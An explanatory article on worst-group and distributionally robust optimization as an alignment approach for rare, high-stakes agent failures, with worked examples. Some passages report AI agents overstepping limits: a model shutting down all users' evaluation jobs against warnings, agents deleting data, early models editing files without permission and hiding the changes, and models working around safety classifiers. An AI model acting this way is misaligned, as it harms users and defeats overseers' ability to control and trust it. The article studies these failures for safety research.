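# Worst-group optimization as a template for AI alignment on rare, high-stakes inputs

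## Why good average behavior can hide rare, severe failures

Worst-group optimization trains a machine-learning model to minimize its error on whichever part of the data it handles worst, whereas ordinary training minimizes its average error over all the data. This is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because some of the situations that matter most for alignment are very rare. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision) may spend nearly all its time on work where a mistake wastes a few minutes, and very little on work where a mistake permanently destroys something. Training that minimizes average error gives the second kind of work almost no weight.

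### Average-case training

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. To train one, developers collect examples, run the model on each, and score every response with a loss, a number that is low for a good response and high for a bad one. Average-case training, also called empirical risk minimization, chooses the parameters θ that make the mean loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

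minimize over θ: (1/N) × [ loss(θ, x₁) + loss(θ, x₂) + … + loss(θ, x_N) ]

The training examples are a sample from an input distribution, which describes the inputs the model may receive and how often each occurs. If the sample is large and the distribution stays the same after release, a model with low average loss in training will usually have low average loss in use. If we divide the distribution into groups, the average loss is the sum of each group's expected loss multiplied by its share of the inputs. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, and the same shares determine how much each group counts in every step. A group that supplies one input in ten thousand therefore has a weight of one ten-thousandth.

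Distribution shift is a change in the inputs between training and use. New kinds of input may appear, or familiar kinds may become more or less frequent. Either way, average performance in training was measured on a different mix of inputs from the one the model now receives.

Averages dominate evaluation as well as training. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) describes mainstream AI research as built around benchmark scores, mean accuracy and expected reward, and warns that a strong average can conceal rare but severe failures. Most of the field would call a 99.9% success rate excellent, but Navaie argues that the remaining 0.1% is the informative part for a safety claim, because those are the cases the claim has to rule out. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in four. One person coded the sample,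 and the confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%, so the pilot shows little more than that even alignment researchers do not always report such results.

### An agent with a million sessions a day

A hypothetical agent handles a million sessions a day. Of these, 99% are routine, 0.99% are unusual, and 0.01% give the agent permission to take irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The loss is 1 when a session fails and 0 when it succeeds, so each group's expected loss equals its failure rate. The developer has two candidate models, X and Y.

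| Group | Sessions per day | Expected loss, X | Expected loss, Y | Failures per day, X | Failures per day, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 990,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 9,900 | 11,880 |
| Unusual | 9,900 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 198 | 198 |
| Irreversible permissions | 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 1 |
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0121 | 10,148 | 12,079 |

Model X has a lower average loss than Model Y, about 0.0101 against 0.0121, so a developer who chooses by the average will release X. X will then fail in about 50 high-permission sessions every day, where Y would fail in one. X's average is still lower because it has 1,980 fewer failures a day in routine work. These outweigh its 49 additional high-permission failures because a botched calendar entry and an erased archive each add 1 to the loss.

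Averaging does not by itself force the developer to choose X, because the developer can give a failure like the erased archive a higher penalty. Since 1,980 divided by 49 is about 40, Y has the lower average penalty once a high-permission failure counts as more than about 40 times as bad as a routine one. But this requires someone to put a figure on the harm in advance, and it requires high-permission sessions in the data. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has roughly a 90% chance of containing none, and a heavier penalty has no effect on sessions that are absent.

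The ranking also depends on how people use the agent. If high-permission sessions grew from 0.01% of traffic to a little over 0.4%, replacing unusual sessions, Y would have the lower average even with every failure scored as 1. Such growth is plausible because people delegate more to agents that have served them well.

Anthropic described this effect in April 2026 in the system card, or published test report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic still counted a few dozen significant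 incidents, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to shut down a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Later models show the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports certain unwanted actions, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That could still mean just under 100 such events per million completions. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

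The same pattern may be appearing across the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, finds that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. The evidence on losses comes from a few public cases, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths in 2026, so it suggests that the largest losses are rising but doesn't establish how fast.

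### Low stakes and high stakes

How much X's 50 daily failures matter depends on whether anyone can recover from them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Average-case training suits this setting. When the inputs change, the model may do badly until developers retrain it on the new inputs, but the total harm stays small because no single decision does much harm.

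Christiano also gives a formal version. Suppose the system makes T decisions, ρ is the most value any one decision can lose, and k is the delay, in decisions, before developers can train on an outcome. The low-stakes goal is for the system's total value to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. The bound is useful only while ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Standard training provably meets a bound of this form when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima. Neural network losses are not convex, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument for them.

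Low-stakes settings can be dangerous too. Christiano points out that a world full of safeguards against sudden change could still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that humans did not understand. Addressing that problem requires an objective that better captures what people want, which focusing on the worst group would not provide.

In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do damage that later training can't repair. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Retraining the agent might prevent another deletion, but it wouldn't restore the season.

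In 2018 Christiano argued that an average-case guarantee on the training distribution is not enough for powerful systems, because a catastrophic failure may cause irreversible damage before anyone can respond. Inputs after release may come from a different distribution, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Even on the training distribution, a catastrophic failure can be improbable enough that it barely changes the average. Christiano concluded that developers need assurance that a system will never fail too badly, even on new inputs and even with small probability. He thought the difficulty of achieving this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with familiar machine-learning methods might prove impossible.

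Every complex system makes mistakes, so the demand to "never fail too badly" looks hopeless if taken literally. Christiano narrowed it by separating benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically or lets an attacker exploit it. Such failures can be very destructive when the stakes are high, but they do not push systematically against human interests, and Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. Christiano hoped for worst-case guarantees because ruling out malign failures on every input is a smaller task than ruling out all mistakes.

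An innocent mistake can still do serious damage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and erased it. Anthropic had found Opus 5 to be its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioral audit. The two findings are compatible because a model can do well on an audit of its inclinations and still confuse two folders.

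Other cases are harder to categorize. Some early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and then hid the evidence. In one case, the model exploited a flaw to edit files without permission, then kept the changes out of the project's version history. This behavior was competent, and Anthropic found signs of concealment in the model's internal activity, but the company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. Christiano acknowledged that the distinction is not always clear. A system that predicts human preferences slightly wrongly, then searches hard for the plan that best satisfies its prediction, starts with an error and ends up working competently against what people want. The distinction matters when choosing a training objective because a loss that measures only damage gives the same score to a deletion made in confusion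 and a deliberate one.

### Three ways for a failure to be rare

Testing can miss a severe failure because the input that triggers it is rare, because a common input only rarely produces the bad output, or because the situation did not occur before deployment.

Model X's failures are easy to miss in ordinary traffic because the high-permission sessions that trigger them are rare. It fails half of those sessions, so a tester who ran it on twenty of them would almost certainly notice. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for severe resource consumption by language models. Average-case evaluation misses this behavior because it is rare under ordinary prompts, but it is disproportionately harmful once triggered. A deliberate search found it in ten models with publicly available weights and two frontier models.

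Bad outputs can also be rare on ordinary inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different responses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows a given behavior. They found that many queries have elicitation probabilities below 1% but above zero, including some that the model refuses almost every time. Test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so deployment can expose failures that testing misses. Suppose each routine session in the example carried a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous output. A test of 1,000 sessions would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A single day of deployment, with 990,000 routine sessions, would have about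 a 63% chance of producing at least one disaster. Extra weight on the high-permission group would not directly reduce this risk, because the failures occur in the routine group and raise its average loss by a millionth.

If a dangerous kind of input never appears in the data or simulator used before deployment, the problem is coverage. A larger sample from the same source does not help, and neither does reweighting, because there are no examples of that input to weight. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that forecasts of the worst deployment case can be wrong when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks.

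Real incidents can combine these causes. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic restricted it to a small group for 24 hours of alignment testing. The testing missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged later in monitored internal use. The company's automated audits covered these behaviors poorly because they could not easily reproduce the long sessions on network-connected computers in which the behaviors arose. Many of the worst behaviors were also so rare that testers would have needed a very large number of transcripts to see them.

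### Four positions and four questions

There are four main positions on what to do about such failures. One is to optimize the worst group through distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the highest expected loss over a stated set of possible deployment distributions; with the three groups above as the set, it selects Y. Another is to minimize worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best that any policy could have done in the same situation, so that training does not focus on situations that are bad whatever the model does. A third is adversarial training, which searches for individual inputs on which the model fails and trains on those. The fourth keeps the average objective and improves the data, so that dangerous situations are common enough in training to affect the average. Their advocates disagree on four questions. Do gains on the dangerous examples in training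 generalize to new inputs? Who defines the groups, when nobody may know in advance which one is dangerous? How much does pessimism worsen routine performance, given that even in the example Y fails in 1,980 more routine sessions a day than X? And can anyone measure rare failures before deployment well enough to tell whether a remedy has worked?

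## The case for optimizing the worst-off group

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) requires the developer to state in advance which deployments the model must be ready for. Training then lowers the model's loss on the one where that loss is highest. The method comes from operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions, where a planner often has to commit to a schedule or stock level before knowing the demand.

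### The objective

In symbols, DRO solves

minimize over θ: maximum over Q in U: E_Q[ loss(θ, x) ]

As before, θ stands for the model's parameters and x for an input. Q is one possible deployment distribution, and E_Q[ loss(θ, x) ] is the model's expected loss on inputs drawn from Q. The uncertainty set U contains every Q that the developer wants to guard against. For a given θ, the inner maximum is the highest expected loss over all Q in U. The outer minimum is over θ, so training looks for the parameters that make this worst-case loss as low as possible. If U contains only the training distribution, the objective reduces to average-case training.

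This objective is attractive because it guarantees a limit on the model's expected loss in deployment. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss that training minimized, provided the deployment distribution lies in U. The guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside U, so the developer's choice of U matters a great deal. A narrow set may leave out the deployment that actually occurs, while a broad one can make the model too pessimistic by preparing it for implausible deployments.

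### Named groups

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, keep the set realistic by building it from groups that the developer already knows to be important. In group DRO, U contains every mixture of m named groups:

Q = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_mP_m

Here P_g is the distribution of inputs within group g, and q_g is that group's share of the mixture. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1, but they need not resemble the shares in training. For the hypothetical agent with a million sessions a day, U includes both a mixture with 0.01% high-permission sessions and one with 30%.

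There are infinitely many mixtures, but the developer has to check only m numbers. If L_g(θ) is the expected loss in group g, the expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses:

E_Q[ loss(θ, x) ] = q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ)

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no mixture of groups has a higher loss than the worst group. A mixture made up entirely of the worst group has exactly that loss. The maximum over all mixtures is therefore the worst group's loss, and group DRO minimizes max( L₁(θ), …, L_m(θ) ).

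Model X has an expected loss of 0.255 on an even mix of routine and high-permission sessions. The loss rises with the share of high-permission sessions and reaches 0.50 when all sessions are high-permission, which is therefore Model X's score. Model Y's score is 0.02, so group DRO selects Y no matter how rare high-permission sessions are.

Y's score of 0.02 comes from the unusual sessions, since Y fails in only 1% of high-permission ones. If training continued from Y, group DRO would next prioritize reducing the loss on the unusual sessions, even though a failure there may do little harm. The objective compares groups only by their losses, so it accounts for severity only if the loss does.

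### The training algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train with an algorithm that keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates both the weights and the model as it goes. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick one of the m groups at random, each with equal probability, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q × loss), where η_q is a positive number that controls how fast the weights react.
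3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights again add up to 1.
4. Change the parameters from θ to θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇loss. The gradient ∇loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η_θ controls the size of the step.

A group with high losses gains weight, and its examples then move the parameters further. The random draw in part 1 also makes high-permission sessions more frequent in training. With three groups, they make up a third of the draws instead of one in ten thousand.

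Two training steps, worked by hand, show how this works. Suppose the agent has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1 that controls its caution. It behaves like Model X at θ = 0 and like Model Y at θ = 1, and each group's loss changes linearly in between. The routine loss is then 0.010 + 0.002θ, the unusual loss stays at 0.02, and the high-permission loss is 0.50 − 0.49θ. Their gradients are 0.002, 0 and −0.49. Training starts from Model X with equal group weights and η_q = η_θ = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, each step uses the group's expected loss instead of the loss on a single session. The first step draws the high-permission group, and the second draws the routine group.

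| | Start | After step 1 (high-permission) | After step 2 (routine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, routine | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.276 |
| Weight, unusual | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.273 |
| Weight, high-permission | 0.333 | 0.452 | 0.451 |
| θ | 0 | 0.2214 | 0.2209 |
| Routine loss | 0.0100 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| High-permission loss | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.392 |

In step 1 the high-permission loss is 0.50, so the group's weight grows from 0.333 to 0.333 × exp(0.50) = 0.550. Dividing by the new total weight of 1.216 gives 0.452. The parameter θ then moves by 0.452 × 0.49 = 0.2214, which cuts the high-permission loss from 0.50 to about 0.39. In step 2 the routine loss is only about 0.01, so the routine weight hardly changes. The routine gradient pulls θ back toward Model X by less than 0.001.

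Average-case training would stay at Model X. The gradient of the average loss weights each group by its share of traffic, which gives 0.99 × 0.002 − 0.0001 × 0.49, or about +0.0019. Since the gradient is positive, only lowering θ would reduce the average loss, and θ is already at zero. Group DRO raises θ to about 0.98, where the high-permission loss has fallen to 0.02. The unusual sessions then set the worst-group loss, which nothing in this example can lower.

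An earlier version of the method trained on only the worst group at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found that this could be unstable and that changing the group weights gradually helped. They also proved that, for convex losses, averaging the parameters over T steps gives a worst-group loss that exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. Neural networks have no such guarantee, but the algorithm worked well on them in experiments and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. With added measures to prevent overfitting, it also raised worst-group accuracy substantially on image and text tasks.

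A large enough fixed penalty already makes the average favor Model Y, but fixed weights can't always replace weights that move. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weighting always reproduces the DRO solution, but finding it is as hard as solving the DRO problem itself. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. In an example they constructed with two data points, the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

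### Subpopulations without names

Group DRO protects only the groups on the developer's list. Minimizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, protects every subpopulation above a certain size, whether or not anyone has thought of it. With α = 0.05, CVaR is the mean loss over the worst 5% of cases, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary average.

Computing CVaR seems to require sorting every case by its loss. In 2000 R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that avoids this:

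CVaR_α(θ) = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × E[ max( loss(θ, x) − η, 0 ) ] }

The extra number η is a loss threshold. Raising it slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(loss > η)/α. The expression is smallest when a fraction α of the losses lie above η, because the two changes then cancel. At that point, the formula adds the threshold to the average excess above it, which gives the mean of the worst fraction α of losses. A developer can use standard training methods to minimize over θ and η jointly.

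The guarantee for unnamed subpopulations takes three lines to prove. Let S be any subpopulation with a share β of the inputs, where β is at least α. For any threshold η,

E_S[ loss ] ≤ η + E_S[ max( loss − η, 0 ) ]

≤ η + (1/β) × E[ max( loss − η, 0 ) ]

≤ η + (1/α) × E[ max( loss − η, 0 ) ]

The first line holds because no loss can exceed η plus its excess over η. The second holds because S contributes β times its mean excess to the overall mean excess, and the other inputs contribute at least zero. The third holds because β is at least α. These inequalities hold for every η, including the one that minimizes the last line, and that minimum is CVaR_α. So every subpopulation with a share of at least α has a mean loss no higher than CVaR_α. No smaller bound would hold for all of them, because the worst α of cases is itself such a subpopulation and its mean loss is CVaR_α.

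CVaR is also a form of DRO. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) defines CVaR's uncertainty set as all distributions in which no input is more than 1/α times as common as in training. With N equally weighted training examples, each example's weight is therefore at most 1/(αN). The worst distribution in the set puts that maximum weight on the examples with the highest losses.

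Duchi and Namkoong show that this can recover a worst-group solution without any group labels. In one of their examples, a model chooses a single number to represent several groups, each scattered around its own center, and the loss is the squared error. Suppose 90% of the data scatter around 0 and 10% around 1. Average-case training gives 0.1. As α shrinks toward zero, the CVaR solution moves to 0.5, which is equally far from both centers and is the answer group DRO would give with group labels.

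With CVaR, the agent's developer can use a rough estimate of harm instead of a precise one. Suppose the developer scores a high-permission failure as 20 and any other failure as 1. Because 20 is below the break-even point of about 40, Model X still has the lower average harm. At α = 0.0001, however, CVaR is the mean over only the worst 100 sessions of the day. Under X, these are 50 high-permission failures and 50 other failures, with a mean of 10.5. Under Y, they are one high-permission failure and 99 others, with a mean of 1.19. Y has the lower CVaR at this level for any high-permission score above 1, so the developer only has to know that high-permission failures are worse than the others.

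### Chi-squared sets and the users who leave

CVaR caps how much more common any input can become. A chi-squared set limits the total amount of change instead. If w(x) is the ratio of an input's frequency under Q to its frequency under the training distribution P, the chi-squared divergence is

D(Q, P) = E_P[ (w(x) − 1)² ]

and the uncertainty set contains every Q whose divergence from P is at most a radius r. A few inputs may become much more common, provided that the rest change little. Some definitions put a factor of ½ in front, including those that Levy and colleagues and Duchi and Namkoong use, so radii from different papers are not always comparable.

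*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) uses such sets to protect minority users when the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. The developer supplies only α_min, a lower bound on the smallest group's share. The paper proves that with radius r = (1/α_min − 1)², the worst-case loss over the chi-squared set is at least as high as every group's loss, so minimizing it limits the worst group's loss.

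That radius is larger than necessary. For a group with share α, w(x) is at most 1/α, so D = E_P[w²] − 1 is at most 1/α − 1. A radius of 9 is therefore enough for a 10% group, whereas their formula gives 81.

As with CVaR, training needs only one extra number, η. The worst-case loss equals the minimum over η of η + √(1 + r) × √E[ max( loss − η, 0 )² ]. Examples with a loss below η drop out of the average, and the square makes the largest losses count most. The limit on a group's loss is tight when everyone in the group has about the same loss, but loose when a well-served group contains a few members with very high losses, because training may then concentrate on those members.

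Protecting minorities at every round of training, not just once, matters because users can leave. In the model that Hashimoto and colleagues analyze, the fraction of a group's users who stay after each round falls as the group's loss rises. New users arrive at a constant rate, and the developer retrains on the current users' data. Under average-case training, a group with slightly higher loss keeps a slightly smaller share of its users. The group then has less weight in the next round, so its loss rises again and more of its users leave. Chance fluctuations can start this cycle even when two groups begin with equal numbers and equal losses.

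They simulated this with two groups whose data required somewhat different classifiers. In most runs of average-case training, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, while DRO kept that group's accuracy at about 80%. In a separate test, DRO maintained 75% accuracy for a group that made up only 1% of users, although the developer had set α_min to 20%. This result is encouraging but can't be relied on, because the theory does not guarantee protection for a group that small.

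In a second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in varying proportions. They recruited crowd workers to retype tweets from one dialect or the other using one of the systems, and collected 1,000 responses. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share of workers who said they would keep using the system rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The workers stood in for real users of each dialect, and the researchers simulated the long-run effect on user numbers from the survey answers, so the evidence that DRO made the system more satisfying for African-American English is stronger than the evidence that it would retain those users.

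A similar loop could affect alignment data. If an agent handles high-permission sessions badly, its users may stop granting it those permissions, and the next training set will contain fewer of the examples it most needs. These sessions would then look safer in the traffic figures, even though the agent was no better at handling them.

### What the guarantee requires of catastrophes

Let the loss be 1 if a session ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let p be the overall probability of catastrophe. A subpopulation that makes up a share α of sessions contributes α times its own catastrophe rate to p. The other sessions cannot contribute less than zero, so the subpopulation's rate is at most p/α.

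The bound turns a limit on the catastrophe rate in rare conditions into a limit on the overall rate. Suppose a developer wants to keep the rate at or below 1% in every subpopulation that makes up one session in 10,000. The overall rate must then be no higher than 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million. A developer who doesn't know where the failures occur can't relax this limit, because all of them might occur in the same subpopulation.

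The running example has a million sessions a day, 100 of them high-permission, and only failures in those 100 count as catastrophes. Model Y has one catastrophe a day, which is a rate of one in a million overall and 1% among high-permission sessions. Model X has 50 a day, so half of its high-permission sessions end in catastrophe, even though its overall rate of 50 in a million may sound reassuring.

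Navaie notes that commercial aviation has a stricter design target for catastrophic failures, below one in a billion per flight-hour. If an agent met the same target per session, its catastrophe rate in any group making up one in 10,000 sessions would be at most one in 100,000. Navaie offers aviation only as an analogy, because alignment lacks the stable conditions and long accident records that make such a target meaningful.

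By the same arithmetic, protecting a group without naming it adds nothing when the loss is all-or-nothing. CVaR at α is then p/α, where p is the overall catastrophe rate, or 1 if p is larger than α. Lowering it means lowering p, which average-case training on the same loss would also do. If every failure scores 1, even a botched calendar entry, CVaR can rank the wrong model as better. At α = 0.05 it is about 0.20 for X and 0.24 for Y, because Y fails more often in routine work. At α = 0.0001 both models score 1, since each has more than 100 failures a day, enough to fill the tail. Hashimoto and colleagues mention a related problem in classification, where the worst-case distribution can consist entirely of misclassified examples that have nothing else in common.

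One solution is to grade losses by severity, as with the score of 20. Another is to define subpopulations by their inputs, so that scattered, unrelated failures no longer count as a subpopulation. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) takes this approach and reports that its models did well on unseen subpopulations in tasks such as predicting wine quality and recidivism. For the agent, this would mean ranking kinds of session by expected loss. The worst 0.01% would be the high-permission sessions under X, at 0.50, and unusual sessions under Y, at 0.02. This would favor Y even if every failure were scored as 1. But the developer would have to estimate a failure rate for each kind of input from a few examples, which is possible only if similar inputs have similar failure rates.

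### The template for alignment

Advocates of worst-case objectives in alignment base their argument on the weakness of averages that Model X illustrates. Navaie concludes that alignment has to bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes replacing expected-score objectives with risk-sensitive measures such as CVaR.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that rare failures can spread as systems copy one another or interact, so making each failure rare may not be enough.

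On this view, DRO supplies the missing objective, and its terms carry over as follows.

| DRO | Alignment | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A deployment condition | Sessions with irreversible permissions |
| Loss | Severity of misbehavior | 20 for an erased archive, 1 for a botched calendar entry |
| Uncertainty set | The mixes of conditions the model may meet | Any mixture of the three kinds of session |
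| α | The smallest condition that the guarantee covers | One session in 10,000 |

Training on this template aims to keep the expected severity of a model's misbehavior acceptable in every condition, however common each one turns out to be. A developer would then not need to predict how quickly users will grant the model more permissions.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give a detailed version of the idea in *Alignment via Generalization*. They represent what people want from a system as a set of requirements, each with its own loss, input distribution and threshold for acceptable loss. Their example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. A model that predicts human driving better than another on wide, empty roads but worse around rare hazards can have the better imitation score and still be catastrophically worse. If hazards have their own requirement, how much they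 count no longer depends on how often they occur, and better driving on empty roads cannot make up for hitting something.

Their training method resembles the group DRO algorithm, but it raises a requirement's weight according to how far the loss exceeds the threshold. This addresses the problem seen with Model Y. If the developer accepts a 5% failure rate in unusual sessions and 1% in high-permission ones, training need not keep reducing failures in unusual sessions once the rate there is below 5%.

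The proof applies to a procedure that trains a new model in each round, with the final system picking one of these models at random for each use. With three requirements, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem calls for about 14,000 rounds. The guarantee also covers only the average over all the models, so an individual model may still violate a requirement, which is a serious gap when the requirement is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

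Researchers already apply parts of the template to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to training on reasoning problems, grouped by difficulty. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies DRO to training on human preferences, because preferences differ between regions and change over time while the training data stay fixed.

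Other work applies the same ideas to a model's responses. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to maximize the average score of its responses on a learned measure of human preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse version that maximizes the average score of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. This addresses bad responses that occur only occasionally on ordinary prompts.

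*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and constrains the whole distribution of harm. Safety-focused RLHF usually limits the average harm of a model's responses, which a few catastrophic ones may barely affect. This method instead requires that the new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. If the reference model is prone to severe harm, the new model can be too.

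### What the mapping assumes

Hashimoto and colleagues base their method on John Rawls's difference principle, which judges an arrangement by how well it treats the worst-off group. This argument does not carry over directly to alignment, because groups of sessions, unlike groups of users, have no claim to fair treatment. High-permission sessions deserve special attention only because failures in them do more harm, so the case for the template depends on whether its groups and losses reflect how much harm failures do.

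The guarantee also depends on which inputs the training data covers, because CVaR, chi-squared sets and group DRO all reweight or resample that data. If the agent gains access to a new kind of system after release, the guarantee does not extend to that system.

Having a few examples may not be enough either. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* that group DRO methods typically assume the training data represent each group accurately. This assumption is doubtful for small groups and for groups that change over time. A model that fails in 1% of high-permission sessions has about a 37% chance of showing no failures in a sample of 100. Konti and colleagues give each group its own uncertainty set, which includes slightly altered versions of the group's examples. This helps with inputs that resemble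 known ones, but the sets would not cover a wholly new kind of danger.

The loss also has to be correct in the rare group, where checking it is often hardest. Christiano's *learning with catastrophes* (2016) defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. He assumed that during training the developer can consult a judge who recognizes catastrophic behavior in a record of what the system saw and did. A person could judge weak systems, but a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. Christiano therefore argued that the judge should be a team of humans and AI that together are more capable than the system in training.

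Worst-group training makes the judge's errors more harmful. If the judge passes an agent that broke a rule and hid the evidence, the recorded loss is low and the group's weight falls when it should rise. If the judge wrongly flags harmless sessions, their group gains weight and training concentrates on a problem that does not exist. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty when they note that high-loss examples from noise or an attacker can look just like a neglected minority.

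Finally, the developer needs either group labels for the training examples or a minimum subpopulation size, α. The model does not need the group labels once deployed. If the developer chooses α instead, any condition rarer than α has no guarantee of its own. Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose the uncertainty set an open question in general. One of their suggestions is to tune it on a small dataset from a subpopulation known to do worse than average. Developers can also use worst-case subpopulation performance to check a model before release. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) presents a method that scores a finished model by its worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size.

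A very small α also requires a lot of computation. Levy and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the number of gradient computations needed to minimize CVaR to a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/α, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Protecting every subpopulation of one in 10,000 could therefore take around 10,000 times as many computations as average-case training, because most examples in any random batch lie outside the tail and contribute nothing to the gradient. A developer who can identify the dangerous group avoids much of this computation by drawing examples from it directly.

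## The case for minimizing worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss

Group DRO raised the hypothetical agent's caution parameter θ only until high-permission sessions failed 2% of the time, as often as unusual sessions did. The failure rate in high-permission sessions could have fallen to 1%, but raising θ further would not have improved the objective because the rate in unusual sessions could not fall below 2%.

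Advocates of worst-case regret would judge a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how far it falls short of the best achievable result in each group. In the example, the lowest achievable failure rates are 1% for routine sessions, 2% for unusual ones and 1% for high-permission ones. Unusual sessions have zero regret at every θ, so they no longer affect the choice. Routine regret is 0.002θ and high-permission regret is 0.49(1 − θ). Worst-case regret is lowest where these two are equal, at θ ≈ 0.996, where high-permission sessions fail 1.2% of the time.

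Compared with stopping at θ ≈ 0.98, the agent has about 0.8 fewer high-permission failures a day and about 32 more routine ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a high-permission failure is than a routine one, so regret, like loss, has to reflect severity.

### When value and regret disagree

The two criteria can also lead to different policies. Suppose a policy's value in a group is the share of that group's tasks it completes. No policy can complete more than a tenth of the tasks in group H, but a policy can complete all the tasks in group N.

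| | Value in H | Value in N | Lowest value | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.10 | 1.00 | | |
| Policy P | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Policy Q | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Maximizing worst-case value selects P, whose worst-case value is 0.10, compared with 0.08 for Q. But P's value is 0.48 lower than Q's in N and 0.02 higher in H. Minimizing worst-case regret selects Q, which falls short of the best possible value by 0.02 in each group, whereas P falls short by 0.50 in N. Q also has the higher average value unless H supplies more than 96% of the inputs. The criterion of minimizing worst-case regret, called minimax regret, goes back to a 1951 article by the statistician Leonard J. Savage.

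A policy can have low regret and still be unsafe. P has zero regret in H but fails at 90% of the tasks there. If each of those failures erased an archive, the developer should keep the agent out of H, or let it stop and ask a person. Letting it stop would raise the best possible value in H, so P and Q would then have high regret there because they carry on.

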